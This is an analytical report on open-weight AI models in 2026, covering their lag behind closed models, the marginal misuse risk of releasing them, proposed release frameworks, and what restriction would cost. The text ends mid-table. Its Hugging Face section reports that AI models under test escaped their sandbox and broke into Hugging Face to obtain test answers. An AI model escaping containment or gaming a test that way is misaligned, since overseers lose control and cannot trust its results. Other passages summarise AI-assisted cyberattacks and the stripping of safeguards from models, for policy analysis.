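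*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October estimate for Epoch AI, gives a longer lag for GLM-5.3. It uses an index of hacking ability, while Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 and Mythos at building attacks. GLM-5.3 could have come close to Mythos at that task while remaining further behind across a wider set.

### The gap in late 2026

| Date of estimate | What the estimate covers | Lag |
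|---|---|---|
| May 2026 (Edwards and Emberson) | General ability, January to May | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| July 2026 (AISI) | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 (Mozilla) | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| September 2026 (Epoch AI) | Visual reasoning about furniture | About 7 months |
| October 2026 (Barry) | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
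| 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

These figures do not show a steady trend, because the methods differ. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) puts the lag at less than a year, which fits all of them. The best US open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was further behind than K3.1 Pro. When Ergo's weights came out on 1 December, it only matched a closed model from 175 days earlier. If Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, the lag would therefore roughly double, at least for a while.

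Forecasts of the lag have a poor record so far. In June, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026), from the company Doubleword, fitted a straight line to the shrinking lag on one index and found that it reached zero around 3 December. The forecast was partly a joke, and Doubleword noted that 18 separate benchmarks did not support it. When that date arrived, Raschka measured a lag of three months.

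In Mozilla's figures, the length of tasks that open models can complete doubled every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models, so open models would catch up in about 11 months if both rates continued. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, instead expects Chinese models to fall up to nine months behind because of chip controls and new obstacles to distillation.

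### What a delay buys

If an open model matches a withheld one after six months, withholding prevents the misuse that would have happened in those months. It may also reduce later misuse, if defenders use the time well. AISI calls this lag "preparation time" for this reason.

A simple model shows how much the second effect matters. Suppose attackers with the model would do $h$ of harm in the first month by exploiting existing software flaws. Defenders have the model too, and each month they remove a fraction $r$ of the remaining danger. If the developer publishes the weights at once, the total harm is

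$$h + h(1-r) + h(1-r)^2 + \dots = \frac{h}{r}.$$

If attackers have to wait $L$ months while defenders work, the total falls to $h(1-r)^L/r$. The delay therefore prevents a share of the harm equal to

$$1-(1-r)^L.$$

When nobody can reduce the danger, $r$ is zero and the harm continues at the same rate. A delay of $L$ months then prevents only $L$ months of harm, or $L/60$ of the harm over five years.

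| How fast defenders reduce the danger | 4-month lag | 6-month lag | 12-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% a month | 59% prevented | 74% | 93% |
| 5% a month | 19% | 26% | 46% |
| Not at all, over five years | 7% | 10% | 20% |

At these invented rates, withholding a model for four months with fast repairs prevents a larger share of the harm than withholding it for a year with slow ones. The delay helps much less if the developer lets nobody use the model, because defenders cannot use it to find flaws.

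Some defenders can fix flaws quickly. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, after gaining access to Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months. Mozilla has skilled engineers and can send updates straight to its users, but a hospital with old equipment may need months to install a fix, if the manufacturer provides one at all. In *a year to fix security*, the programmer jyn thinks AI has made finding and fixing flaws fast, so getting the fixes to users is now the hard part.

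Publishing a fix can help attackers until users install it, because attackers can find the flaw by reading the changed code. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM-5.3 on fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model produced working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 of computing each. Preparing the experiment cost over $100,000, and similar attempts on Chrome failed. GLM-5.3 needed less than two days to produce a working attack, while Firefox and Chrome now send updates every week.

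The model also does not account for new software flaws. Programmers keep writing faulty code, and a stronger AI model can find flaws that the last one missed, so defenders need early access to each new generation. If developers keep providing it, defenders can stay a few months ahead for as long as open-weight models lag behind.

A biological weapon is much closer to the bottom row of the table. The first Covid-19 vaccines received emergency approval about 11 months after the virus's genome was published, a record time, and their developers could not have started before they knew which virus to target. Six months of warning that a model can help people make pathogens does not let anyone fix the human immune system's vulnerabilities. Governments could use those months to introduce slower measures, such as screening of synthetic DNA orders.

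A delay that prevents only a small share of a very large harm can still be worthwhile. If publishing a model would add a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year, a six-month delay would avoid about half a percentage point of risk. AISI warns against applying the hacking results to other abilities, so they are a poor guide to how long such a delay would last.

The delay also ends gradually, because most people cannot run a model as large as K3 without a hosting provider. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched the best closed models within a year. Someone who wants to use a dangerous ability in complete privacy but cannot afford to rent a large cluster may have to wait longer than the headline lag between closed and open-weight models.

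## How much harm does open release add?

The case for withholding a model's weights depends on the marginal risk of releasing them, which is much harder to estimate than the model's capabilities. A propagandist who can't download the newest model may instead use last year's, pay for a closed one, or hire writers.

### Six steps for estimating marginal risk

In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for estimating marginal risk, adapted from threat analysis in computer security. An analyst describes the threat, the risk without open models, the existing defences, the evidence that open models add to the risk, how easy the added risk is to defend against, and the uncertainties and assumptions behind the estimate.

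CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites, is a useful example of machine-written disinformation because it has used both closed and open-weight models. It rewrites real news articles with a political slant and publishes them on sites that imitate local newspapers. In September 2025, the security company Recorded Future linked the network to Russian military intelligence and reported that it had set up at least 200 new sites since March.

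The existing risk was substantial. Propagandists wrote fake news by hand for decades, and DC Weekly, one of the network's older sites, began using OpenAI's closed model GPT-3 in September 2023. Morgan Wack and colleagues found that DC Weekly then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and that readers found them about as persuasive as the earlier ones. So a closed model had already given the network much of the benefit of automation.

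Platforms can also remove the accounts that spread the articles, web hosts can take down the sites, and the developer of a closed model can ban the network from using it.

Open weights remove only the last of these defences. According to Recorded Future, by 2025 CopyCop was running uncensored versions of Meta's Llama 3 on its own machines, so no AI company could read its prompts or close its account. The harm added by open release is only the difference between what CopyCop achieved with Llama and what it would have achieved with a closed service, which nobody has measured. CopyCop might have opened a new account each time a provider banned it, as the companies that distilled Claude did, with some expense and some interruptions.

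Platforms can defend against the added harm fairly easily, because they can remove an account whether a person or a model wrote its posts. The main uncertainties are how many people read the sites, whether the articles change anyone's opinions, and whether platforms will keep paying staff to find such networks.

Kapoor and colleagues scored seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. Musser's 2023 study of disinformation addressed neither existing defences nor evidence of marginal risk. An incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but it can't show by itself that open models make society less safe.

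Kapoor and colleagues also applied the framework to sexual images made without the subject's consent, and judged the marginal risk to be considerable. People already made such images with Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 of them with older software. But anyone can fine-tune an open image generator to depict a specific person, non-experts can then run the tuned model on a laptop, and victims have few defences.

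### Influence operations and fraud

In experiments, language models write propaganda about as well as people do. Josh Goldstein and colleagues (2024) surveyed 8,221 Americans. About 24% of those who read no article agreed with the propaganda's claims, compared with 47% of those who read real covert propaganda and 44% of those who read GPT-3's version. Since GPT-3 was no more persuasive than the human writers, its main advantage was cost.

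Open weights may matter more for persuasion in conversation, because anyone who has them can train the model to persuade. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models in political conversations with almost 77,000 people. When they trained a Llama model with only 8 billion weights to choose its most persuasive replies, it became about as persuasive as OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. But their participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot about politics, while a propagandist would still have to find an audience, however easily the model generates text.

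The evidence on fraud is similar. Fredrik Heiding and colleagues (2024) sent 101 volunteers emails designed to make them click a link. Generic spam fooled 12% of the recipients, while personalised emails fooled 54%, whether human experts or AI models had written them. The models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were both closed. Automation helps a criminal who can't afford an expert, but one who already employs an expert gains mainly speed.

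Criminals have sold chatbots built on open-weight models since at least 2023, when the seller of a tool called WormGPT said it used EleutherAI's GPT-J. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks found two later products under the same name, one that ran on Mistral's open-weight model Mixtral and one that sent its requests to xAI's closed model Grok. If buyers are content with either, the open model adds little harm, but Mistral can't cut off the Mixtral version the way xAI can cut off the Grok one.

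Bengio and colleagues conclude that the use of AI for scams and fraud is well documented, but that there is little systematic data on how common or severe it is. The FBI counted $16.6 billion in reported losses to internet crime in 2024. Victims rarely know whether a model wrote the message, let alone which model, so nobody can say what share of these losses is due to open-weight models.

### Cyberattacks

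In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues also applied their framework to automated searches for software flaws and judged the marginal risk of open models to be low. Attackers had used other automated tools for years, defenders could use the same models to find and fix flaws first, and there was no evidence that criminals had successfully used an open model this way. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not drastically change the balance between attack and defence.

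Open models have since become much more capable. By late 2026, GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks, and Kimi K3 had completed a simulated attack on a company network. Defenders still have better tools, largely because developers of closed models give them early access to models such as Claude Mythos Preview. The low marginal risk of an open release therefore depends partly on other companies keeping stronger models closed.

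The documented attacks with open-weight models are much less impressive than the test results. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team reported malicious software called LameHug, which attackers had emailed to government officials. LameHug used Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 2.5 Coder to write commands for collecting documents and information about the victim's computer. The team attributed it, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group in Russian military intelligence. Any competent programmer could have written those commands in advance, so Qwen probably added little. LameHug also accessed Qwen through Hugging Face's hosted service, which could have blocked its requests.

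A month later the security company ESET announced that it had found the first AI-powered ransomware, PromptLock, which used the smaller gpt-oss model. Researchers at New York University had made PromptLock as an experiment, and it had not been used to attack anyone.

One of the most serious documented campaigns used a closed model. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state-backed hackers had attacked about 30 organisations, with Claude doing 80 to 90% of the work. Anthropic discovered the campaign because the hackers were using its servers, while Z.AI has no record of what people do with downloaded copies of GLM-5.3. Public cases therefore probably understate the misuse of open models, though it is hard to know by how much, and they don't show that closed models cause more harm. OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-2, because monitoring forums could only detect misuse that people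 discussed there.

### Biology

Biology has better experiments than cybersecurity, though less observed harm. Zhang describes three ways to test whether a model gives dangerous help: automated questions, attempts by experts to get harmful material out of it, and uplift trials. An uplift trial compares people who have a model with people who don't, so it measures marginal risk more directly than a test of the model alone. Kapoor and colleagues cite two early trials in which a language model did not significantly improve people's access to information about biological attacks, compared with the internet.

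Information may not be the main obstacle, however, since laboratory work requires manual skill and practice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more realistic trial, in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had access to an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone attempted harmless tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to work out the methods and choose the materials themselves, and those judging the results did not know which group each participant was in.

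| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed cell culture, among those who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The trial found no significant difference between the groups, but with only nine successes it could not rule out a large one. The 95% confidence interval ranges from AI users being about a quarter as likely to finish as the others to being 2.6 times as likely. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. A modest benefit seems more likely than none.

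Participants with AI asked for their first materials sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right ones, because the models were often wrong about which genetic sequences and materials to use. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. High scores on biology questions therefore overstated how much the models would help a beginner in a laboratory.

The trial used closed models with their safety classifiers switched off, which made them more like open-weight models. By most estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, they had matched the trial's models in general ability by early 2026. The trial is a reasonable guide to how much an open model could have helped a novice then, but a poorer guide to what K3 or its successors can offer.

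Other trials measure different things. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a study in which 57 novices answered questions and wrote code on computers. Such tasks can test planning but not whether someone can keep cells alive. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against comparing such estimates directly. It recommends measuring planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure separately, and reporting results by type of user. A lone amateur may gain information but still lack the skill to use it. A well-funded state programme gains proportionally less, but a small improvement could matter more there because it already has laboratories and specialists.

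*Beyond the Binary* acknowledges that no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models has occurred, but argues that this is not evidence of safety. Arithmetic supports this argument when the events are rare. Suppose a biological attack happens once in 50 years on average, and open models double the rate. The chance of two years without an attack would fall only from 96% to 92%, so two such years would be almost no evidence about whether the models made an attack more likely.

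### Small additions that accumulate

A common objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that a series of small additions can produce a large total. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this the "boiling frog" scenario. Suppose each new open-weight model increases the risk of some harm by 5% compared with the models already available, and a developer considers 5% acceptable. After ten releases the risk is

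$$1.05^{10} \approx 1.63$$

times its original level, an increase of 63%. After 15 releases it has more than doubled. Each developer can truthfully report that its own model added only 5%.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* traces the problem to the choice of baseline. A pre-AI baseline compares a new model with a fixed point, such as the technology of 2023, and would show the whole 63%. A post-AI baseline compares it with the most dangerous models already available, and would show 5% every time. The paper reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which baseline they used. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that developers of open-weight models in particular should not justify each release by comparing it with the previous one.

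A percentage increase also doesn't show how large the added harm is. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a 5% increase in fatal heart attacks would be much worse than a 5% increase in fatal shark attacks. It recommends stating added risk in absolute terms, such as expected deaths.

Even a model no more capable than its rivals can add risk. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examine company policies that let a developer weaken its safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. Doing so is harmless only if criminals know about the competitor's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues doubt that these conditions usually hold.

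The same conditions matter for open releases, and so does how easily people can run the model. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the open-weight model Beam has 501 billion weights and needs a quarter to a third as much computing to run as many models of its class. At four bits per weight, Beam would fit on about four chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, while K3 needs at least twenty. If the two gave equally dangerous advice, many more people could afford to run Beam privately.

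Reflection AI assessed Beam's marginal biological risk partly through a small trial with novices, which found no statistically significant difference between Beam and K3. This is weak reassurance, because a small trial could not detect small increases in risk that accumulate across releases. With the 6.6% completion rate of Hong and colleagues' internet group as the baseline, a trial would need about 90,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5% relative increase. Ten successive models could each raise the risk by 5%, for a total increase of 63%, without any of their trials finding a significant difference.

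Defenders of the framework can reply that Kapoor and colleagues never required analysts to use the newest models as the baseline. Analysts can compare a release with other situations, including hypothetical ones, so those worried about accumulation can use a fixed starting point. Analysts using the framework also consider how defences will change. If each release adds 5% to the risk and better defences then remove 5% of the new total, ten releases leave the risk about 2.5% lower than it began, because $1.05 \times 0.95$ is slightly less than one.

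One developer also achieves little by withholding its model if the other nine release theirs. The total still rises by 55%, instead of 63%. Williams and colleagues reply that this reasoning lets the least careful company set the standard for everyone. Both points seem right, and together they suggest that companies cannot control the total by comparing their models with their rivals', so an outside body would have to track it against a fixed baseline.

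AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) defends openness more generally, arguing that governments should permit powerful open models unless they have strong evidence of an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. In August 2025 it found little evidence that open models were materially increasing catastrophic risk. Permitting release by default is sensible for harms that appear gradually and that people can reverse. It works less well for biology, where the available trials can't detect small increases in risk and the first clear evidence might be a catastrophe.

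### From assessments to release rules

Developers already use marginal risk to justify releases. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compared a programming model with three similar open-weight models on chemical and biological tests. The model scored at or below their level, so the report concluded that publishing it was unlikely to add catastrophic risk. OpenAI likewise said that its tests of harmfully retrained gpt-oss models, run by Wallace and colleagues, contributed to its decision to publish. Both comparisons used existing models as the baseline, so neither measures how much risk has accumulated since before those models appeared.

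*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts this with mature safety-critical industries, which usually decide in advance how much total risk is acceptable and then check how much remains after their precautions. Frontier developers have no shared baseline, and some change theirs as competitors release new models.

The framework Tse and colleagues published in November 2026 is the most detailed attempt to write release rules for open weights. Under it, the developer assesses where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what the weights could do at worst, and how well society could withstand the harm, then puts the model in one of three zones.

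In the green zone, the remaining risk is broadly acceptable, and the developer can publish the weights in full. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with further measures, such as staged release, gated access, or offering the model through an API while the developer decides whether to release the weights. In the red zone, the model has crossed a limit on an ability such as biology or hacking, and the developer suspends its release.

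A model qualifies for the green zone only if modified versions of it, including uncensored and maliciously fine-tuned ones, also pose an acceptable risk. Tse and colleagues explain this by dividing potential misusers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and groups with resources comparable to the original developer's. Because one professional team can remove a model's safeguards for everyone, the developer has to assess what the strongest likely attacker could produce, even if it is mainly worried about amateurs.

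Marginal risk has a smaller role in the framework, where it determines how much checking a release needs. A model that exceeds the best closed models should get the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, one that equals them should get standard tests, and one well below them needs only lighter measures. Closed models are a questionable baseline because their developers can ban people who misuse them, so an open model could be well behind the best closed models and still give criminals something new. The best open-weight model already available would be a better baseline. The level that counts as "well below" also rises whenever the best closed models improve, so within a few years a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview could qualify for the lighter measures.

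Tse and colleagues partly guard against this with the fixed limits of the red zone and a recommendation that developers periodically review how risks have accumulated. But they call for a "holistic judgment" in choosing a zone and give no numerical test, which leaves a developer that wants to publish with a lot of discretion.

Two other proposals from 2026 would give outsiders a larger role. *Beyond the Binary*, posted in February though dated July 2025, proposes making models more open as their developers show that the models are safe. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, from October, sorts AI systems into three tiers by who should have them.

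| Question | Tse and colleagues, November | *Beyond the Binary*, February | *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The developer | The developer, under standards that government safety institutes help to write | Regulators or an independent evaluation body |
| What does the decision depend on? | Risk after likely modifications, and society's defences | Demonstrated safety against specific threats | Capability, autonomy, area of use, and purpose and safety record |
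| When can anyone download the weights? | In the green zone | For most models, below a safety threshold still to be set | In the learning tier, and sometimes in the exploration tier |
| What happens to more dangerous models? | Staged or restricted release, or suspension | Downloads for credentialed researchers, or test environments that hide the weights | Controlled access for vetted organisations, with no public weights |

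*Beyond the Binary* is the least specific of the three because it leaves the thresholds to safety institutes and specialists in fields such as biosecurity, but it gives a good example of why common thresholds would help. In 2025 Anthropic put extra safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because the model might help people make dangerous weapons, while DeepSeek published an update of R1 that outscored Opus 4 on general benchmarks. The two companies may have been measuring different things, but outsiders could not check because Anthropic had not disclosed its specific tests and thresholds.

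*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* is much stricter. It assigns each system the highest tier that any of its four criteria indicates:

$$T = \max\{T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S\}.$$

$C$ stands for capability, $A$ for autonomy, $D$ for how serious the consequences could be in the area of use, and $S$ for the system's purpose and safety record. A moderately capable model that can act on its own for long periods would therefore fall in the frontier tier, and its developer could not publish the weights. Since most leading open-weight models in 2026 can work as agents, the rule might bar nearly all of them from open release, including K3.

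The safety criterion could be even stricter, because a system whose safeguards people can remove gets the narrowest access its tier allows or moves up a tier. Tampering worked on all 21 models in TamperBench, so the rule, applied literally, would push almost every open model upward, even small ones that would be fairly harmless without safeguards. The green zone in Tse and colleagues' framework works better here because it depends on whether the modified model would be dangerous, not just on whether someone could modify it.

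The MAIAM proposal acknowledges that weights leak, that some developers will publish regardless, and that concentrating frontier models in fewer hands has drawbacks. According to the proposal, tiers would make the spread of such models slower and more expensive but would not stop it. Any of the three schemes would also need better measurements than developers have now. A regulator could assign K3 to a tier today, but current trials are too small to show how much harm that decision would prevent.

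## What is lost when open release is restricted?

Restricting a model's release may prevent some misuse, but it also keeps the weights from researchers, companies and public bodies that would have used them well. Supporters of open weights say that restrictions would harm independent research, competition, privacy, national self-reliance and defence against attack. American companies argued about these claims in July 2026, after reports that US officials were considering banning US businesses from using Chinese open-weight models.

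### The letter and Amodei's reply

The argument began soon after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. ComplexDiscovery reports that nearly 200 startups wrote to President Trump on 22 July, warning that a ban would raise their costs and entrench a few dominant American providers. Two days later a group of larger companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which does not mention China. The signatories asked Washington to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models, give startups and researchers more access to computing, and invest in shared datasets and testing tools.

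The letter's signatories argued that open weights let organisations build on advanced models without paying frontier prices for every task, and that they increase competition among model developers, chipmakers and cloud companies. They added that customers can keep control of their data and avoid depending on one provider. The signatories conceded that nobody can recall published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they said that closed models can also fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They also argued that defenders need models comparable to the advanced AI attackers already use. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) was surprised that the signatories also defended distillation as a normal technique.

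The first version had 25 signatories, and by 3 August there were more than 270. Many of them profit from open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, Meta and Mistral publish them, Hugging Face hosts them, and Andreessen Horowitz invests in startups that want cheaper AI. OpenAI and Google, which joined within about a day, earn most of their AI revenue from closed models. But both also publish smaller open models, and signing did not commit them to publishing anything more.

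Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a company post on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous abilities were "a public good". He agreed that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. But he disputed that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely.

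Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for military dominance or repression. Such a government could keep its best model secret, so a ban on open weights would do nothing about this threat. He also worries about cyberattacks and biological weapons, but criminals would ignore a rule that applied to law-abiding American businesses. He proposed other measures: keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, acting against industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

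Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but wrote that this had never been his goal. Anthropic would still gain from the chip controls and action on distillation he proposed instead, since both would slow its Chinese rivals. Kahn (2026) reported in August that the company was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue, nearly all of which depends on customers preferring Claude to something cheaper. Nvidia has the opposite interest in chip controls, because they would reduce its sales.

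### Research and auditing

Some research on how models work requires the weights, and Tse and colleagues add that testers who have the weights can attack a model with the same tools as a real adversary. Even ordinary experiments can require more information than a closed service provides. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that many conclusions are valid only under assumptions that researchers can currently check only for open-weight models. For instance, a linguist comparing a model's word probabilities with people's reading speeds has to know that no hidden prompt or filter changed the results. The linguist can also keep a copy of an open-weight model so that others can repeat the experiment after the developer stops offering the model.

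Scientists often use open-weight models. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million articles and found 157,446 that used language models in research between January 2023 and June 2026. Among the 2026 papers that relied on a single family of models, such as GPT or Qwen, 44.0% chose one with open weights. Among papers that used several families, 87.2% included an open one.

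These figures do not show that the research needed open weights. Qwen accounted for half of the open-weight choices in single-family papers, while use of Llama and Mistral fell. After adjusting for factors such as research field, Dunivin estimates that 37.1% of single-family papers from Chinese institutions used Chinese open-weight models, compared with 9.2% of papers with no observed link to China. Dunivin concludes that scientists are not turning to open science in general. Some researchers in China may have had few alternatives, since Anthropic does not sell Claude there.

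Customisation is better evidence of what would be lost, because researchers use the weights to do it. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025) finds that scientists customised open models in 40% of the cases where they adopted one, compared with 18% for closed models. The study covers image models as well as language models. Some closed services also allow fine-tuning, so some of that work could have been done without open weights.

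Restricting only the most capable models would hinder science much less than restricting all of them. Older models are good enough for many experiments, including most research on detecting machine-written text. The newest models are also hard for a university to run, and *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) recounts the criticism that even fully open releases fail to democratise research because they still require data-centre computing. As Landay pointed out, many research questions also require the training data, which open weights do not include.

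Restricting open release would most harm research on the dangers of the most capable models. If a behaviour appears only in those models, outsiders cannot study it in older ones. Developers could give selected researchers deeper access, but they would then be choosing who audits them.

### Competition and price

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) contains the largest estimate of what open models are worth. Nagle and Yue combined benchmark scores with prices on OpenRouter, where customers can switch easily between models. Closed models handled about 80% of the tokens and cost about six times as much as open ones on average. They estimate that if customers had switched from a closed model whenever a better-scoring open one cost less, the world would have saved $24.8 billion in 2025, about 70% of its spending on this kind of service.

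That sum is money customers could have saved but didn't, so it is a poor measure of what a ban would have cost them. Nagle and Yue also estimated that having to switch to closed models would cost users of open ones only $350 million to $1.23 billion. This estimate could be far too high or too low, because they extrapolated from a marketplace with just under 1% of the market. They also left out the value of fine-tuning, and closed developers might charge more if they had no open rivals.

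Customers may have good reasons to pay extra for closed models. In Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, Nagle accepts that switching is expensive for a company that has built its software around a closed model. Benchmarks with public questions also tend to overstate how well open models perform, so some of the money that appears wasted probably bought better work. Nagle is chief economist at the Linux Foundation, which signed the letter.

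Open models' share has grown quickly since. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* shows their share of tokens on a gateway run by the software company Vercel rising from 28.4% on 24 June 2026 to 62% on 22 August. One gateway doesn't represent the whole market, but after this increase the 2025 estimate of current users' losses looks out of date. 许's *便宜又能打！美国企业越来越爱用中国AI* reports that Chinese models' share of US companies' tokens on OpenRouter rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to a peak of 46% in 2026. The American startup Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek in June and expected to save millions of dollars within months.

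The savings are largest on routine work. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites a developer's estimate that an hour of AI-assisted programming costs about $10 with a leading US model and under 50 cents with DeepSeek. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that open models offer the best value at low and medium prices, while closed models perform best. A rule that stopped only the most capable open releases would therefore not affect most cheap models at first. But if the capability limit stayed fixed, those models could not improve past it, and customers who needed a more capable model would have to pay a closed developer's price.

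### Privacy and local control

A hospital that runs a model on its own computers doesn't have to send patients' records to another company, and it may not have to accept a worse model. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) compares nine models on decisions about cancer care. Running the test cost $2.07 with the open-weight GLM-5 and $38.60 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and a cheaper model did at least as well as GPT-5.5. But both figures are prices for hosted services, and a hospital that ran the model itself would pay more.

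ComplexDiscovery notes that an organisation running its own model becomes responsible for repairs, monitoring and responding to incidents, which a hosted provider normally handles. A small clinic may protect its records less well than a large cloud company would. A closed developer can also promise by contract not to keep a customer's data, which is enough for many businesses, though the customer has to trust the promise.

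Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) gives another reason to run models locally. Even tens of milliseconds is too long for a car or a rescue drone to wait while data travels to a distant server, and the connection might fail. This is a good argument for small open models, but it has little to do with K3, which is far too large to run on a drone.

### National self-reliance

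The US export-control order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026 was a clear warning to governments outside the United States. A foreign ministry that had built its work around Fable would have had to stop or find a replacement, while a downloaded model would have kept working. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the administration's approach as volatile. Open weights also matter to countries that cannot afford to train a leading model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that communities in poorer regions could miss out on AI's benefits without them.

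A downloaded model gradually falls behind newer ones, and the country using it then depends on a foreign company to publish a better one. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so a country that downloads them to avoid depending on the US government comes to depend on companies that the Chinese government can regulate. Landay told Stanford HAI that if "open" only means downloadable, the result is the "same concentration of power, different flag." That is too harsh, because a government with the weights can at least keep using and adapting them after a dispute. It would still need chips, and the United States controls exports of the best ones.

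### Defence and the Hugging Face breach

During the July dispute, supporters of open weights often cited an attack on Hugging Face by autonomous AI agents, which lasted from 9 to 13 July. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models were responsible. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model on hacking problems with reduced safeguards. The models escaped from a test environment meant to keep them off the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test, and broke in to get them.

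Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that a system that uses language models to sort security alerts noticed the intrusion. Staff then had to work out what the agents had done from a log of more than 17,000 actions. They tried closed models first, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) summarises a later Hugging Face report that identified these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. None of the passwords or keys in the log left the company's systems.

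Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, concluded that open models are the fastest way to give every defender the abilities that attackers have. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, argued that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models perform without difficulty. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports both views and notes that Delangue's business is built around open models. Hugging Face was more cautious in its disclosure, where it recommended having a capable local model ready before an emergency and said the experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

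The breach shows that a closed model's safeguards can lock out a legitimate defender at a bad moment, and that an open model can solve the problem. It also supports the signatories' point that a closed developer can lose control of its models. It does not show whether open models help defenders more than attackers overall, because an attacker can use GLM-5.2 with equally little interference. Closed models carried out the attack, but this is weak evidence about the safety of ordinary closed services because OpenAI had weakened the safeguards for a test.

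Giving security teams trusted access to closed models is another remedy. After the breach, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme, which gives vetted security teams fuller use of its models. If Hugging Face had had this access earlier, it might not have needed GLM-5.2, though it would have had to send the log to another company. Vetting works best for well-known organisations with time to apply, and a small business in the middle of an attack may lack both the reputation and the time.

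Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues (2026) provide broader evidence about defence in *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights*. They tested 26 models on 50 tasks. In each task, the model reads a report about an intrusion, searches computer logs for traces of it, and writes a rule to detect it next time. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Model | Weights | Score | Cost of all 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-flash | Open | 0.74 | $2 |
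| Kimi K3 | Open | 0.72 | $32 |
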